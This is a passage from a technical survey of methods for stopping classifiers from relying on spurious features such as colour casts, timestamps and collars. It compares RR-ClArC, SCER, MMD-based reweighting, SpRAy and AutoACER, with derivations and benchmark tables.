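h · w = (h · w₀) / (1 + λ hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

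The penalty divides the weight along h by 1 + λ hᵀΣ⁻¹h. In this example, the average of x₁² is 2, the average of x₂² is 1.25, and the average of x₁x₂ is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If h is the unit vector along x₂, hᵀΣ⁻¹h is 2/(2 × 1.25 − 0.96²), or about 1.27. The noise is Gaussian, so the accuracies can be calculated from the normal distribution.

| λ | Weight on core input | Weight on spurious input | Accuracy when s = y | Accuracy on counterexamples |
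|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 99% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 86% | 82% |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The weight on the core input more than doubles, although the penalty does not act on it. As the spurious weight shrinks, the ordinary loss can fall only if the core weight grows. Accuracy on the majority of examples falls from 99% to 84%, which is the best possible from x₁ alone.

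With the penalty, accuracy on counterexamples barely depends on having any in the training data. If s equals y in every training example, the unpenalised model gets 9% of later counterexamples right, and a penalty with λ = 10 raises this to 82%, the same as before. The information that the 2% of counterexamples would have supplied now comes from h. The calculation assumes ideal conditions, with unlimited data, an exact h and a two-weight model that cannot memorise examples.

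A value of λ means little by itself, because the penalty also depends on the length of h and the scale of the activations. In the formula, doubling the length of h has the same effect as multiplying λ by four. In Dreyer and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the best λ was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0.

### Tests on four image datasets

Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on the three inserted features that they had used to measure the accuracy of CAVs, and on one that occurs naturally:

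- **Bone Age:** hand X-rays in five age ranges. They brightened 20% of the images in one range.
- **ISIC:** skin lesions in eight classes. For ResNet-18, 12.5% of the melanoma images contained the hidden message, compared with 8% for the other two networks.
- **ImageNet:** photographs in 1,000 classes. They added a timestamp to half the images of tench, a kind of fish. To strengthen the shortcut, they also put timestamps on 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled those images as tench.
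- **CelebA:** faces sorted by whether the person is blond. Visible collars are rare among blond people in this set, so networks learn to treat a collar as evidence of dark hair.

In the first two datasets, only the chosen class contained the artifact during training. Every image in the biased test set had the artifact, and none in the clean test set did. For CelebA, the biased test set contained only photographs with collars. All networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the uncorrected networks received the same ten extra epochs as the others, but without a penalty. For RRR, the researchers supplied exact masks for the timestamps, heatmap-derived masks for the collars, and whole-image masks for brightness and the hidden message.

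Each cell gives the accuracy in percent on the clean test set, followed by the accuracy on the biased one.

| Data | Network | Uncorrected | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
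| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
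| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had higher biased accuracy than RRR in all twelve comparisons. The gap was widest for brightness, which no mask can isolate. RR-ClArC also scored 5 to 13 points higher on the timestamps, even though RRR had exact masks for them, so the lack of a suitable mask is not the only reason for the gap. On CelebA, the two methods differed by 2 points or less, which is within the margin of error.

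Clean accuracy usually fell by less than 4 points. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions. As in the linear example, some drop is likely whenever the direction overlaps with a useful feature.

The quality of h considerably affected the corrected network's accuracy. On VGG-16 with the three inserted features, the difference of means gave higher biased accuracy than any direction taken from a linear classifier. This matches the ranking by alignment with the true shift, so the errors in the classifier directions affect the corrected network.

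### Correcting a single class

A timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench, but similar shapes help to identify a digital clock, a scoreboard or an odometer. RR-ClArC can target the tench score alone by setting the tench weight in m to 1 and the others to 0. To test this, Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp to an image. Penalising all class scores lowered VGG-16's accuracy on clean images of these 20 classes, whereas penalising only the tench score preserved it.

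The narrower penalty also protects fewer class scores. A timestamp on a photograph of a fish no longer raises the tench score, but it can still raise the score for "digital clock". If a feature is irrelevant to every class, as the colour cast is in the tissue images, random signs are the better choice.

### Errors that remain when the slope is almost gone

On the skin lesions, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of VGG-16's slope along h to about 3% of its original value, but the hidden message still lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 57.0%. Increasing λ further would achieve little, because there is hardly any slope left to remove.

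One possible cause of the remaining gaps is that h describes only the average effect of the message, so the network can still respond to the part of each image's shift that points elsewhere. The objection about local slopes is another possible explanation. If it is right, the gaps should be larger for VGG-16, where several nonlinear steps follow the penalised layer, than for the other two networks. This was true for the skin lesions (17.3 points for VGG-16, 7.3 for ResNet-18 and 3.1 for EfficientNet-B0) and the timestamps (5.9, 2.5 and 3.1), but not for Bone Age, where VGG-16 had a gap of only 1.1 points and EfficientNet-B0 had one of 7.3. The networks also differ in other ways, and the hidden message was weaker for EfficientNet-B0, so these results cannot separate the two causes.

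## Penalising differences between groups in the representation

RR-ClArC estimates the colour direction once, so it then has to freeze the layers that compute the activations. If training recomputes the direction at every step, the whole network can keep learning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) does this with a method called SCER, which compares the groups' average activations and discourages the last layer from using the part of the difference that comes from the spurious feature. Related penalties act on the activations themselves and push the network to represent purple and pink tissue alike.

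### How SCER works

SCER uses the activations that enter the network's final linear layer. It needs a class label and an attribute label for every training image. At each training step, it does the following:

1. It averages the activations within each group.
2. Within each class, it subtracts the mean for one attribute value from the mean for the other, takes the absolute value of every entry, and averages the results over the classes. This gives the spurious direction, Δ_spur.
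3. Within each attribute value, it does the same with the means of the two classes. This gives the core direction, Δ_core.
4. It measures how closely the final layer's weights align with each direction.

In the tissue data, Δ_spur compares purple and pink images with the same diagnosis, and Δ_core compares cancerous and healthy images of the same colour. Without the absolute values, Δ_spur would be the average of the two same-class signal CAVs.

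Let βⱼ be the final layer's weights for class j, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Park and colleagues define the alignment of βⱼ with a direction Δ as

βⱼ · Δ / (‖βⱼ‖_Σ ‖Δ‖_Σ), where ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv)

They average this over the classes and multiply by ‖Δ‖_Σ, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. The spurious part of the penalty is therefore

L_spur = average over classes of βⱼ · Δ_spur / ‖βⱼ‖_Σ

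The numerator is the change in a class score when the activations move by Δ_spur, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that score across images. L_core has the same form, with Δ_core in place of Δ_spur. The full loss is

Group DRO loss + λ_spur × L_spur − λ_core × L_core

The minus sign means that training rewards the network for using the core direction, which RR-ClArC does not do. The first term is the weighted worst-group loss from Group DRO, so SCER adds a penalty to Group DRO rather than replacing it.

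### How the spurious and core parts determine worst-group error

The theorem behind SCER covers two classes and two attribute values. It assumes that:

- the activations in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance Σ in every group;
- the attribute shifts the mean by the same Δ_spur in both classes, and the class shifts it by the same Δ_core for both attribute values;
- both classes are equally common, and so are both attribute values;
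- the correlation is extreme, so the minority groups have almost no training examples.

For a linear classifier with weights β, let c = β · Δ_core / ‖β‖_Σ and s = β · Δ_spur / ‖β‖_Σ. In the tissue case, c is how many standard deviations the cancer score rises when healthy tissue becomes cancerous, and s is how many it rises when pink becomes purple.

The training data then contain only healthy pink and cancerous purple images, whose average scores are c + s apart. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between them, so both groups have an error rate of Φ(−(c + s)/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Cancerous pink images score s lower than cancerous purple ones, which leaves their average only (c − s)/2 above the threshold. Healthy purple images are in the same position on the other side. The worst-group error is therefore

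Φ((|s| − c)/2)

Park and colleagues write ±s instead of |s|, with the sign depending on which groups do worse. Their main text omits the factor ½ from the core part, but their proof includes it.

Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, Δ_core has length 2, Δ_spur has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. Park and colleagues show that standard training produces weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + Δ_spur), which here gives c = 1.1 and s = 2.5. The error is 4% in the groups seen in training and 76% in the other two. Weights along Δ_core alone give an error of 16% in every group.

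This explains why a classifier should avoid Δ_spur, but not how to estimate it. Estimating it, like estimating a CAV, requires at least one class with images of both colours, so SCER cannot work in the theorem's most extreme case, where both minority groups are empty.

### Where the loss departs from the theorem

The proof uses signed differences and a single weight vector, whereas SCER uses absolute values and a separate weight vector for each class. The paper's appendix does not justify either change.

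Taking absolute values can change the direction completely. Suppose purple raises one activation by 1 and lowers another by the same amount. The signed difference is (1, −1), but SCER records (1, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 1) does not respond to colour, because the two changes cancel, yet its weights align perfectly with the recorded direction. A classifier with weights (1, −1) responds strongly to colour but has zero alignment with that direction.

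Averaging over the classes can also hide reliance on colour. With two classes, only the difference between the weight vectors affects the prediction. If β₂ = −β₁, the two alignments cancel and L_spur is zero, however much the network relies on colour. The weights start out random, but training moves them towards being opposites. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, changes the two vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so it can increase their difference but leaves their sum unchanged, while weight decay shrinks the sum. RR-ClArC uses random signs to prevent the same cancellation.

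Even with signed differences and one weight vector, the loss would penalise s rather than |s|. For a given c, the error in the theorem is lowest at s = 0, but the loss keeps falling as s becomes negative and the classifier relies on colour in the opposite way. The Group DRO term limits this, because the classifier would start to do badly on the majority groups.

Applying the penalty to β₁ − β₂, using signed differences and squaring the result would fix all three problems. With the current loss, good results for SCER are weak evidence for the mechanism in the theorem.

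### Results on images and text

Park and colleagues tested SCER on four image datasets and two text datasets. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, these were:

- **MetaShift:** cats and dogs, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors;
- **ColorMNIST:** handwritten digits in two classes, where colour predicts the class in 80% of training images;
- **CivilComments:** online comments, where mentions of demographic groups predict the label "toxic";
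- **MultiNLI:** pairs of sentences, where negation words predict that the two contradict each other.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. LISA, a rival method, trains on blends of two examples. The next parts of this section explain ElRep and MMD.

| Data | Smallest training group | Standard training | Group DRO | Best method other than SCER | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
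| Waterbirds | 56 | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.0% (DFR) | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% (ElRep) | 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 196 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.9% (MMD) | 86.7% |
| ColorMNIST | 3,002 | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.4% (reweighting) | 73.6% |
| CivilComments | 1,003 | 63.7% | 70.6% | 73.7% (LISA) | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% (Group DRO) | 76.8% |

SCER beats standard training by a wide margin on every dataset except MetaShift, but its lead over the best rival is at most 0.8 points. The standard deviation across SCER's runs ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 points, so most of these leads could be due to chance.

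SCER's lead over Group DRO also depends on how well Group DRO is tuned. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues used published results for Group DRO with early stopping, which ends training before the network memorises the counterexamples. On Waterbirds, Group DRO then reached 90.7% and SCER 91.7%, which reduced the gap from 12.6 points to 1.0. SCER led by 1.3 points on CelebA and by 2.5 on a version of CivilComments with only four groups. It led by 4.4 points on MultiNLI, but the Group DRO figure used there, 73.5%, is lower than the one in the table.

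Park and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by setting λ_spur and λ_core to zero, which leaves plain Group DRO. On ColorMNIST with 95% agreement between colour and class, accuracy was 70.7% without the penalty, 71.6% with either part alone and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, it was 89.0% without the penalty, 91.1% with the spurious part, 91.0% with the core part and at best 91.4% with both. The penalty therefore added about two points in these tests, and most of the improvement over standard training came from Group DRO.

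Replacing ‖·‖_Σ with the Euclidean norm lowered accuracy on ColorMNIST from 72.8% to 70.0%, slightly below Group DRO. One possible reason is that, with the Euclidean norm, a network can increase L_core just by making all its activations larger. With ‖·‖_Σ, larger activations scale the numerator and denominator equally.

### A larger advantage when counterexamples are scarce

All these groups are much larger than the tissue groups of 8. Park and colleagues came closer to that case by strengthening the correlation in ColorMNIST, and in one version they removed a group.

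| Colour agrees with class | Smallest training group | Standard training | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 1,469 | 7.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 731 | 10.1% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| 90%, one group missing | 0 | 9.7% | 44.1% | 59.6% |

A quarter of the labels in ColorMNIST are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would score about 75%. That leaves little room for improvement in the first three rows. In the last two, SCER leads Group DRO by more than 15 points, far more than the variation between runs. This is the best evidence that SCER helps when counterexamples are scarce.

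SCER did slightly better with a group missing than with 138 images in the smallest group. The sizes of the other groups may explain this. In the version with a missing group, one class has 3,000 images of one colour and 11,751 of the other, so that class alone gives a precise estimate of Δ_spur. In the 99% version, both minority groups are small. The estimate from one class also has to hold for the other, which is more likely with coloured digits than with tissue.

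SCER also tolerated errors in the attribute labels. When another algorithm predicted the labels with about 70% accuracy, SCER's overall test accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 54.6% for Group DRO.

### Shrinking the representation without attribute labels

ElRep, which tied with SCER on CelebA, does not estimate a spurious direction. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, stack the activations of many examples into a matrix Φ and minimise

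ordinary loss + λ₁ ‖Φ‖_* + λ₂ ‖Φ‖_F²

The singular values of Φ measure how strongly the activations vary along different directions. The nuclear norm, ‖Φ‖_*, is the sum of these values, and penalising it removes weak directions entirely. The squared Frobenius norm, ‖Φ‖_F², is the sum of their squares, and penalising it mainly shrinks strong directions, so several related features can survive together. Wen and colleagues give the example of a bird's head and wing. With the nuclear norm alone, the network relied mostly on the head and could fail when something covered it.

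In a simulation with an unseen test environment, the average squared error fell from 63.9 without a penalty to 12.8 with a simplified version of the nuclear norm, and to 11.8 with both norms. The standard errors of the last two figures are about 4, so the second norm's contribution is uncertain. Adding the second norm reduced the share of core coefficients that were exactly zero from 49% to 35%, but it also reduced the share of spurious coefficients that were exactly zero from 68% to 56%.

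The penalty does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. Wen and colleagues expect core features to correlate more strongly with the label, but in the tissue data colour agrees with the diagnosis in 98% of training images. A strong, simple feature like colour could survive the penalty while weaker signs of cancer disappear. ElRep's results in Park and colleagues' tests varied accordingly. Even combined with Group DRO, it reached only 72.1% on MetaShift, less than standard training, and 46.5% on ColorMNIST.

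### From average activations to whole distributions

A difference of means misses some ways a network can encode colour. Suppose an activation is always 0 for pink images, and is 1 for half the purple images and −1 for the rest. Both colours have a mean of 0, but a later layer can identify colour perfectly from the activation's absolute value.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in average value that any function ω in a chosen set Ω can produce:

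MMD(P, Q) = max over ω in Ω of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q)

In practice, Ω comes from a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two activation vectors are. If Ω contains the kernel's functions up to a fixed size, the maximum has a simple formula:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. With the linear kernel k(a, b) = a · b, the averages depend only on the means μ_P and μ_Q:

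MMD² = |μ_P|² + |μ_Q|² − 2 μ_P · μ_Q = |μ_P − μ_Q|²

With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared length of the difference of means, which is zero in the example. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−|a − b|²/2), it is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

An MMD penalty is stricter than SCER or RR-ClArC because it penalises any information about colour in the activations. The other two methods let the network represent colour as long as the output does not depend on it.

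### Reweighting so that the penalty does not erase the diagnosis

Because colour and diagnosis nearly coincide in the tissue data, making the two colours indistinguishable would also make the diagnoses almost indistinguishable. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this by giving each image a weight that depends on its class y and attribute value v:

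u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

The weighted data behave like a sample in which colour and diagnosis are independent. Each majority image in the tissue data gets a weight of 0.25/0.49, or 0.51, and each counterexample gets 0.25/0.01, or 25. Training then minimises

weighted ordinary loss + α × weighted MMD² between the attribute values

After weighting, cancerous images make up half the total for both purple and pink images, so diagnosis doesn't affect the comparison. With a linear kernel and equally common classes, the penalty is the squared length of the average difference between purple and pink images of the same class. This difference is SCER's Δ_spur with its signs restored.

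Makar and colleagues assume that the class and the attribute both affect the image but do not cause each other, and that the image contains everything needed to recover the class's own effect on it. Under these assumptions, the best possible classifier for data in which the class and attribute are independent ignores the attribute, and its loss stays the same however the correlation changes. They also prove that, under further technical conditions, if a classifier's MMD is at most τ, its average loss on data with a different correlation is at most 2τ higher than on the independent data.

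Without the weights, a classifier that uses only the core feature has an MMD above zero, because its output differs between the group of mostly cancerous images and the group of mostly healthy ones. A strong penalty would therefore rule out this classifier, which is the one the penalty is intended to favour.

### Why the penalty can reduce the number of examples needed

Reweighting alone would be enough with unlimited data. With limited data, the few heavily weighted images make the result vary greatly from sample to sample. Makar and colleagues argue that the penalty reduces this variation by ruling out models that depend on colour.

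They show this for a linear model with weights w of length at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the average purple and average pink inputs in the independent data. An MMD of at most τ forces |w · Δ| ≤ τ, so the part of w along Δ can have a length of at most τ/|Δ|. Let B_s be the greatest length of any input's component along Δ, and B_r the greatest length of the remainder. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels, and a low value means that training loss is a better guide to test loss. For n examples from the independent data, its upper bounds are

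- limit on the length of w only: A √(B_r² + B_s²) / √n
- limit on MMD as well: (A B_r + τ B_s/|Δ|) / √n

If τ = 0 and inputs vary twice as much along the colour direction as elsewhere, so that B_s = 2B_r, the second bound is smaller by a factor of √5. Reducing the first bound to the same level would take five times as many examples. The restriction does not exclude the best classifier, which has no weight along Δ. However, a smaller upper bound does not necessarily mean a smaller error. When colour and diagnosis are correlated, the guarantee also gets weaker as the largest weight grows, and that weight is 25 in the tissue data.

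Makar and colleagues tested the prediction on their own version of Waterbirds. Even when background and bird type were uncorrelated in training, networks with the MMD penalty did better than the others if the backgrounds were chosen for clarity, but all the methods did about equally well with the full range of backgrounds. When the background agreed with the bird in 90% of training images, the reweighted penalty did best, especially on test data with a very different correlation.

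They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays after removing images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The table gives the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without clinical findings, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Sex uninformative in test data | Same correlation as in training |
|---|---|---|
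| Standard training with weight decay | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting with weight decay | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| MMD penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MMD penalty within each class | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Reweighted MMD penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

When sex is uninformative, reweighting improves on standard training by 0.07, and the penalty adds another 0.06. Without weights, the penalty lowers accuracy when the correlation holds, as the theory predicts. One training image in ten was a counterexample, compared with one in fifty in the tissue data.

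### Groups with eight images or none

In the tissue data, eight healthy images carry half the total weight of all 400 purple ones, so a weighted average of the 400 is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 31. SCER's group means are imprecise for the same reason, and taking absolute values makes this worse, because random errors that would partly cancel between the classes all become positive.

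Another problem is that networks usually train on small batches of images, which may include none from a rare group. Park and colleagues use batches of 108 images by default for image networks. A random batch of that size from the tissue data would contain about one healthy purple image on average, and 31% of batches would contain none. Their published algorithm does not specify how to handle Δ_spur when a group is missing from a batch.

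A batch of 16 would contain no healthy purple image 85% of the time. Every purple image would then be cancerous, and the reweighted MMD would again penalise the network for telling the diagnoses apart. Comparing colours within each class avoids this error but leaves very few images to compare. Makar and colleagues point out that if 10% of images belong to one class, a batch of 16 contains only about two from that class. In their tests, the within-class penalty did much worse than the reweighted one at this batch size.

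A network can also satisfy these penalties by memorising the eight healthy purple images. It can then give them the same activations as healthy pink ones, while new purple images still produce the old shift. Makar and colleagues warn that MMD on the training data can underestimate MMD on new data for this kind of reason. RR-ClArC's frozen layers can't memorise the images during the correction, but they may have done so earlier, which would distort the CAV.

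If a group is empty, the formula for Makar and colleagues' weights divides by zero, and their theory excludes this case. A penalty can still compare colours within the other class. SCER uses this comparison to constrain the final layer's weights, which apply to every image, so the constraint carries over to the missing group if colour shifts the representations of both classes in the same way. With MMD, matching purple and pink healthy tissue does not directly constrain how the network represents pink cancerous tissue.

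## Finding a spurious feature that nobody has named

All the penalties so far require someone to suspect the colour cast and label images as pink or purple. If nobody has noticed it, the first task is to find it. A person can inspect what the network responds to, software can test a list of candidate features, or an algorithm can search the activations for patterns that accompany errors. Most of these approaches still need some counterexamples in the data, though nobody has to label them as such.

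### Grouping images by their heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts images by what the network used to classify them. In place of attribute labels, it needs a trained network, images with class labels, and a person who can tell whether a pattern is relevant to the task. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the procedure has four steps:

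1. Compute a heatmap for every image by passing the class score back through the network. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, neuron i receives the relevance rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) rⱼ. The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the class score.
2. Measure the similarity of every two heatmaps u and v, for example as exp(−|u − v|²/2σ²), and keep only the links between near neighbours.
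3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and their row sums in a diagonal matrix D, and find the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. These vectors change little between strongly linked images, so images with similar heatmaps get similar coordinates.
4. Cluster the coordinates or plot them in two dimensions, inspect the images in each cluster, and label them.

In a set of handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red and the rest white, the zeros formed two clear clusters, one that the network had classified by colour and one that it had classified by shape. One can use labels from such clusters to compute a CAV, which RR-ClArC can then penalise.

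Like masks, pixel heatmaps cannot isolate a colour cast. SpRAy can instead use the relevances of activations in a deeper layer, where different channels may represent different features.

### Label accuracy with ten counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to their combined training and validation images, which included ten from each minority group. The table shows how many images they assigned to each minority group and what share of these belonged there. It also includes the follicle data, which have larger minority groups, for comparison.

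| Data | True size of minority groups | Images assigned | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Blond hair, both versions | 10 per group | no usable labels | – |
| Tissue, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 11 in one class, no usable labels in the other | 73% |
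| Tissue, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Ovarian follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

The labels were nearly perfect only for Squares, which has the simplest spurious feature. For smiling faces, the 30 images in the first group included six of the ten real counterexamples and 24 false ones.

Errors like these make the CAV a worse estimate of the true direction. In the earlier illustration with 512 activations, ten correctly labelled counterexamples and 490 other images would give an expected cosine of 0.57 with that direction. With the labels for smiling faces, the expected cosine falls to 0.22 in one class and 0.40 in the other. These figures are for random errors, but images in the same cluster probably have something else in common, and the CAV would include that too.

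More images can compensate for poor labels. In the asymmetric tissue data, the healthy class contains 250 images of each colour, and SpRAy's colour labels there were only 71% and 65% correct. In the same illustration, these labels would still give a cosine of about 0.66, higher than ten perfect labels would give. The low accuracy in such a balanced class means that scarcity is not the only cause of SpRAy's errors.

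Delzer and Bender suggest several other reasons. The watermark on the faces varies continuously in opacity instead of being present or absent, and gender is a combination of many cues. The counterexamples may also be too different from one another to form a cluster. Memorisation could contribute to this, because a network that fits each counterexample using details unique to that image may produce a different heatmap for each.

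SpRAy sometimes found a different feature. In the symmetric tissue data, it grouped images by the black bar that happened to predict healthy tissue, and in the hair data it often grouped them by background colour. Finding the black bar is useful to someone looking for unknown problems, but penalising it would not stop the model from relying on the colour cast.

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms, and only DBSCAN gave usable labels, and only occasionally. They usually had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many layers and settings. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares and one of the last layers for most other data. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters, and some of the best clusters came from heatmaps that were hard to read. Delzer and Bender point out that someone who did not already know the spurious feature might not have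 found the same clusters. Their reported accuracies are therefore probably higher than they would be for a feature that nobody has named. Even with this advantage, the corrected networks usually did worse with these labels than with the true ones.

### Estimating how much each attribute affects the label

SpRAy relies on a person to decide which clusters are suspicious. AutoACER, the method introduced in *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023), instead uses the data to estimate which attributes in a given list are spurious. It needs a label for every attribute on every training example, and a way to produce a version of each input with one attribute changed.

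The first stage estimates the causal effect of each attribute a on the class label y:

e_a = P(y = 1 if one sets a = 1) − P(y = 1 if one sets a = 0)

A spurious attribute has zero true effect on the label. The simpler of the two estimators trains a network g(x, a) to predict the label from the input and the attribute, then averages g(x, 1) − g(x, 0) over the inputs. The second, called Riesz, also learns a representation meant to adjust for other influences on the label.

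The second stage trains the classifier f to respond to each attribute by the estimated amount:

ordinary loss + R × Σ_a average of [f(x with a = 1) − f(x with a = 0) − e_a]²

R is the penalty strength. If the estimated effect of colour is zero, the penalty discourages any change in the output when pink tissue becomes purple. If the estimate is 0.3, the penalty encourages a change of 0.3. A core attribute can therefore keep its influence, but any error in the first stage's estimate becomes part of the target in the second stage.

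Kumar and colleagues prove that the data can identify the true effects in two situations. In one, the label depends only on the observed input, as when annotators label a text after reading it, and changed versions of the input are available. In the other, the attribute list includes every attribute that affects the label. There is no guarantee when the label affects the input. Tissue images could belong to the first situation or to this last one, depending on whether the diagnosis comes from a pathologist looking at the same image or from other tests.

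### What happens when the estimated effect is wrong

Kumar and colleagues tested AutoACER on three main kinds of data and varied how often the spurious attribute agreed with the label or its causes. The first was synthetic sentences, with or without a hidden cause of the label. The second was images of the digits 3 and 4, where digit and colour together determined the class and rotation was spurious. The third was tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment. The suspected attribute was the tweet author's race, inferred from dialect, and a language model rewrote the tweets to change the race-specific wording.

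The table gives the Riesz estimates for the spurious attribute. The correct value is zero for the first three rows and presumably for the tweets too.

| Data | 50% agreement | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, all causes observed | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sentences, one cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

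The estimates get worse as counterexamples become rarer, which is when a penalty would be most useful. At 99% agreement, the digit data still had about 80 counterexamples among 8,000 training images, five times as many as the tissue data had.

Even so, AutoACER reduced reliance on the spurious attribute, which Kumar and colleagues measured as the change in predicted probability when they changed that attribute. In all three kinds of data, AutoACER generally had the lowest or nearly the lowest reliance of the methods they compared. On the sentences with a hidden cause, it also had the best accuracy, averaged over examples where the spurious attribute agreed with the label and examples where it did not. On the digits and tweets, it was about as accurate as most other methods.

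The tweet results show that a more accurate model can rely more on a spurious feature. The most accurate method, which trained on rewritten tweets with their original labels, relied on race even more than standard training did. Kumar and colleagues did not explain this result.

They do offer a theorem to explain why wrong estimates can still help. It covers a linear classifier whose inputs are already separated into core and spurious features, and it uses a different penalty:

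Σ_a (size of the weights on a) / |e_a|

The penalty is six times as heavy on an attribute with an estimated effect of 0.05 as on one with an estimated effect of 0.3. With one core feature, one spurious feature and weights of fixed total length, a strong enough penalty puts all the weight on whichever feature has the larger estimated effect. Large errors in the estimates are therefore harmless as long as the core feature still has the larger estimate.

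By the same calculation, the penalty favours the spurious feature if the ranking is wrong. The ranking was wrong for the sentences with a hidden cause. At 80% agreement, the Riesz estimate was 0.42 for the spurious attribute and 0.29 for the core one, whose true effect was 0.29. The theorem therefore cannot explain why AutoACER worked there. A simpler explanation is that a target of 0.42 still lowers reliance on the spurious attribute if the uncorrected network would have responded to it more strongly. In separate tests, Kumar and colleagues set the target for the spurious attribute to wrong values, including some above 0.5, and found little effect on accuracy or reliance over a wide range of penalty strengths.

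Changed versions of the input are the hardest requirement to meet. Anyone who can recolour tissue convincingly can also create counterexamples, as with CAVs. AutoACER adds a way to proceed when it is unclear whether the recoloured image should keep its original label.

### Taking candidate attributes from captions

*Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) uses a vision-language model to find candidate spurious features. The model writes a caption for every training image, and the paper's method, SPUME, treats each noun and adjective in the captions as a possible attribute. SPUME needs class labels and a suitable captioning model, but no hand-labelled attributes.

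SPUME then scores every pair of a class y and an attribute a:

score(y, a) = tanh |log (accuracy on class y with a / accuracy on class y without a)|

The score is zero when the two accuracies are equal and approaches 1 as their ratio grows. If the network classifies 100% of healthy pink images correctly but 50% of other healthy images, the score for "healthy" and "pink" is 0.6.

This score can fail to detect a spurious feature when the network has memorised the counterexamples, because SPUME computes it on training images. The network for the tissue images had 100% training accuracy in every group, which gives colour a score of zero. Its worst-group accuracy on test images was 9.2%, and accuracies of 100% and 9.2% would give a score of 0.98. Scoring the network before it has memorised the counterexamples, or on images it has not trained on, would avoid this.

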